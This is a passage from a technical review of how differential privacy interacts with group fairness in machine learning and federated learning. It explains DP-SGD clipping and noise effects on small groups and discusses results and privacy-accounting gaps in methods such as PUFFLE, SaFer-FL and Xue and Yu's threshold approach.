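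Protecting one record may not be enough for someone who has several. A film-rating app might hold 100 ratings from one user, each labelled with the user's sex. An epsilon of 1 for each rating could mean an epsilon of 100 for the user.

### Why private training can hurt small groups

The standard method for training a model with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it calculates a separate gradient for every example in the batch, shortens (clips) any gradient longer than a limit C, and adds random noise to their sum. Clipping limits how much one example can change the model, and the noise hides the effect that remains.

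Clipping can affect groups unequally. Suppose a batch has 90 men whose gradients have length 1 and 10 women whose gradients have length 4 and point the opposite way. Without clipping, the total is 90 − 40 = 50 in the men's direction. With the clipping threshold C set to 1, it is 90 − 10 = 80. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) attributes the harm to minorities to their often longer gradients, which clipping shortens more, pulling the average towards the majority.

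Clipping can also cancel a fairness correction. Giving a woman's record a weight of 5 makes its gradient five times as long, but if the gradient was already at the clipping limit, clipping cuts it back to its original length. Drawing her record five times as often, as FairBatch might, would avoid this, but each extra use reduces her privacy.

Noise adds to the problem because a small group has less data to outweigh it. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, prove a bound on each group's loss. The part of the bound due to privacy is proportional to

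1 / (group's share × clipping factor × feature-to-noise ratio)

The clipping factor is smaller for groups whose gradients are clipped more. The feature-to-noise ratio measures how strong the patterns the model must learn for a group are relative to the noise. All else being equal, this part of the bound is ten times as large for a group that makes up 5% of the data as for one that makes up 50%. The proof covers a small network and artificial data, so it explains the direction of the effect better than its size. Suleymanov and colleagues write that, in the worst cases, noise can reduce accuracy for a small group to nearly zero.

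Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, cite evidence that a larger group can lose more from differential privacy than a smaller one if its data are harder to learn. Very strict privacy can narrow the gap between groups by making the model almost random for everyone. In their own experiments, private training on the Adult dataset widened the accuracy gap between women and men, but not the gap in the area under the ROC curve.

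An earlier study suggested that the harm mostly disappears if developers tune the training settings for the private model instead of reusing the ordinary model's settings. Demelius and colleagues found that tuning could improve the trade-off but didn't reliably remove the harm. Trying many settings on private data also uses up some of the privacy budget.

Changing how gradients are clipped may reduce the disparity between groups. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) lets the clipping limit change during training but stops it from falling so low that it erases minority groups' updates. Another method scales all gradients by the same factor, which preserves their relative lengths, but Demelius and colleagues doubt that it works well across different training settings.

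### Early attempts to combine fairness and privacy

In *Enforcing fairness in private federated learning* (2021), Rodríguez-Gálvez, Granqvist and colleagues protect all of a person's data at an epsilon of 2. Each client sends a gradient for the ordinary loss and, for each group, error totals and further gradients. Secure aggregation adds up these messages, and the server sees only a noisy total.

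They tested the method on Adult and on images of handwritten digits, where the groups were three combinations of pen and background. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, followed by the fairness gap in points. The gap is measured in false negative rates for Adult and in accuracy for the digits.

| Training | Adult | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 85.1%, 12.1 | 96.0%, 13.4 |
| Clipping only | 84.4%, 16.9 | 94.6%, 16.6 |
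| Clipping and noise | 84.7%, 14.8 | 80.7%, 40.9 |
| Clipping, noise and fairness | 85.1%, 0.1 | 9.3%, 1.5 |

On Adult, clipping widened the gap, and the fairness method almost closed it without losing accuracy. On the digits, the fair private model was no better than guessing, so its gap was small only because it failed every group. With so few people, the noise needed to hide one person's contribution also obscured the fairness signal. When Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues reduced the noise to the level that a population 100 times larger would need, the fair model reached 90.3% accuracy with a gap of 7.4 points. Without the fairness method, accuracy was 95.1% and the gap was 15.7 points.

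Padala, Damle and Gujar (2021), in *Federated Learning Meets Fairness and Differential Privacy*, handle fairness and privacy in separate steps. Each client trains a fair model, then trains a second model with DP-SGD to imitate it, and shares only the second. Accuracy fell as epsilon fell, but fairness followed no steady trend. They tested only two to five clients. They also enlarged two of their datasets by duplicating records, mainly from minority groups. A given epsilon protects a person less well when the data contains several copies of their record, so the minority groups may have had the weakest privacy.

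### PUFFLE: one budget for three uses

Corbucci, Heikkilä and colleagues (2024), in *PUFFLE*, let a federation choose both an epsilon and a target for the demographic parity gap. Each client combines the gradient of its ordinary loss with the gradient of a fairness penalty:

g = (1 − λ) · g_loss + λ · g_fair

The client raises λ when its gap is above the target and lowers it when the gap is below. The privacy budget, which protects individual records, has three parts:

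- **ε₁** covers training with DP-SGD.
- **ε₂** covers the noisy gap that the client uses to adjust λ after every training step.
- **ε₃** covers the counts of positive predictions in each group, which the client sends in every round it takes part in.

The total epsilon is the sum of the three. A client that the server selects in 30 of 100 rounds reports its positive predictions 30 times, and each report adds to its epsilon. It sends the group sizes only once, because they don't change. The server uses these reports to give clients with only one group the approval rates they need to calculate a gap.

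The table shows results for CelebA with 150 clients, an epsilon of 5 and a model that predicts whether a person is smiling. Targets and gaps are in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy or fairness | 90.8% | 17.0 |
| Privacy only | 87.4% | 15.1 |
| Fairness only, target 4 | 71.4% | 2.6 |
| PUFFLE, target 12 | 81.5% | 10.3 |
| PUFFLE, target 9 | 80.7% | 8.5 |
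| PUFFLE, target 4 | 68.3% | 4.0 |

Fairness reduced accuracy far more than privacy did here. Privacy alone lowered it by 3.4 points, while fairness alone lowered it by 19.4 points at the strictest target. The paper's abstract gives the largest accuracy loss as 17%, but accuracy in the last row is 22.5 points lower than in the first.

Weakening privacy didn't consistently improve accuracy. With a target of 9, raising epsilon from 5 to 8 lowered accuracy from 80.7% to 73.9%. Corbucci and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each combination of target and epsilon, and this tuning may have affected accuracy more than the change in noise did.

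The loss of accuracy also depended heavily on the data. On US census data with states as clients, PUFFLE cut the gap from 23.6 to 6.7 points at an epsilon of 1, and accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 77.1%. On Dutch census data, a similar reduction at an epsilon of 0.5 lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 63.3%.

The stated privacy budget doesn't cover everything in the published algorithm. Clients send performance metrics to the server without noise, and they use their exact local gap to set λ at the start of each round. Adding noise to both and counting them toward the budget would fix this, but might reduce accuracy.

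### SaFer-FL: what does its epsilon cover?

SaFer-FL, the framework from El Bacha and colleagues, is a form of global reweighting that uses secure aggregation for both the subgroup counts and the models. Each client adds its share of the noise to the model it sends.

The weights differ from PrivFairFL's only in the numerator, and this difference has no effect on training. It is meant to balance the groups better, but the numerator is the same for all four subgroups, so it cancels out when each client divides its weighted loss by the sum of the weights. Any advantage over PrivFairFL must come from something else, such as using exact counts.

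The tests used logistic regression with sex as the sensitive attribute, with 75 clients for the MovieLens film ratings and 20 for COMPAS. Each cell shows accuracy, the equalized odds gap (here, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates) and the size of the EOD, with gaps in points.

| Method | MovieLens | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.4%, 14.1, 9.1 | 70.8%, 7.6, 12.1 |
| SaFer-FL, no noise | 62.0%, 1.4, 0.03 | 70.4%, 1.8, 2.5 |
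| SaFer-FL, epsilon 10 | 61.2%, 3.2, 2.0 | 69.4%, 2.3, 3.5 |
| SaFer-FL, epsilon 5 | 59.8%, 3.8, 3.6 | 68.8%, 1.8, 2.9 |
| SaFer-FL, epsilon 1 | 58.8%, 4.2, 0.1 | 68.0%, 4.3, 7.0 |

Accuracy falls steadily as epsilon falls, but the fairness gaps don't always grow. On COMPAS, both gaps are smaller at an epsilon of 5 than at 10. On MovieLens, the EOD is almost zero at an epsilon of 1, but the equalized odds gap of 4.2 implies that false positive rates still differ by about 8 points. Accuracy there is also barely above the roughly 58% that a model could get by always predicting a high rating. The results have no error bars, so some of the changes may be due to chance.

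El Bacha and colleagues say that the whole process has a formal differential privacy guarantee. The algorithm they print doesn't support this, for four reasons:

- **Counts:** clients add noise to their models but not to their subgroup counts. The server therefore learns the exact totals, which can expose a person.
- **Clipping:** the amount of noise must depend on how far one record or client can move the model. The algorithm has no clipping step or other limit on this.
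- **Rounds:** the clients train for 300 rounds, but the paper doesn't say whether epsilon covers one round or all of them. If an epsilon of 1 covers one round, simple addition gives a total of 300.
- **Protected unit:** the paper doesn't say whether epsilon protects a record or a client. In MovieLens, each client is one user with many ratings, so protecting a single rating would do little to hide the user's sex.

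Adding noise to the counts would use little of the privacy budget by comparison, because clients report them only once. The epsilons in the table are therefore best read as labels for different amounts of noise rather than as privacy guarantees.

### Four sources of error

Experiments like these can't easily separate the losses caused by privacy from those caused by fairness. *Federated fairness-aware classification under differential privacy* (Xue and Yu, 2026) separates them in theory, for a method that protects individual records and sets a different approval threshold for each group. Clients use half their data to estimate, with noise, how likely people with given features are to have a positive label. They use the other half to find thresholds that bring the demographic parity gap within a chosen limit.

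To find the thresholds, the server needs the number of people who score above each possible value. Publishing a separate noisy count for each of 64 values would use the privacy budget 64 times. Clients instead count people in nested intervals, dividing the score range into halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Each person falls into one interval per level, so six levels use the budget only six times. With eight score bins, for example, the number of people in bins 4 to 8 is the count for bin 4 plus the count for the upper half.

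Xue and Yu bound how much worse the resulting classifier is than the best one that meets the limit. Their measure doesn't count accuracy gained by being less fair. The bound has four parts, which depend on the number of clients (S), the number of records per client (N), the number of features (d), how smoothly the chance of a positive label changes with the features (β), and how few people score close to the thresholds (γ).

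The table shows the values of the four parts for five clients with 2,000 records each, two features, and β and γ both equal to 1. The values leave out constants and logarithms, so they are meaningful only in comparison with each other.

| Source of error | Formula | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to classify | (SN)^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+d)) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
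| Privacy in classification | (SN²ε²)^(−β(1+γ)/(2β+2d)) | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.079 |
| Fairness without privacy | (SN)^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Private cost of fairness | (SN²ε²)^(−(1+γ)/(2γ)) | 0.00000005 | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |

The two fairness terms apply only if the most accurate classifier would break the fairness limit. The private fairness term exceeds the non-private one when each client has fewer than 1/ε² records, as in the last column. Comparing the exponents shows that it would be the largest of all four terms only if γ were also greater than 1 + d/β.

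The theorem's assumptions imply that γ can't exceed 1 when the fairness limit matters. If γ were above 1 for every threshold near the right one, nobody would score in that range. But the theorem also assumes that moving the thresholds changes the gap, which can happen only if some people do score there. As the data grow, the error added by choosing fair thresholds privately therefore shrinks faster than the error added by learning the classifier privately, and becomes a small part of the total. It could still be the largest part in small samples, where the missing constants matter.

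This conclusion may not hold for small minorities, because the theorem assumes that each group makes up at least a fixed share of the population. The theorem also assumes that every client's data come from the same distribution, which excludes cases like the college example.

In the formulas, the privacy terms also grow when the same total number of records is divided among more clients, because SN²ε² falls. In simulations, Xue and Yu divided 7,200 records among one to five clients, and the classifier made more mistakes as the number of clients increased. Their tests on Adult and law school data used only one client, so they show how privacy and fairness interact on real data but not how much dividing the data among clients worsens the results.
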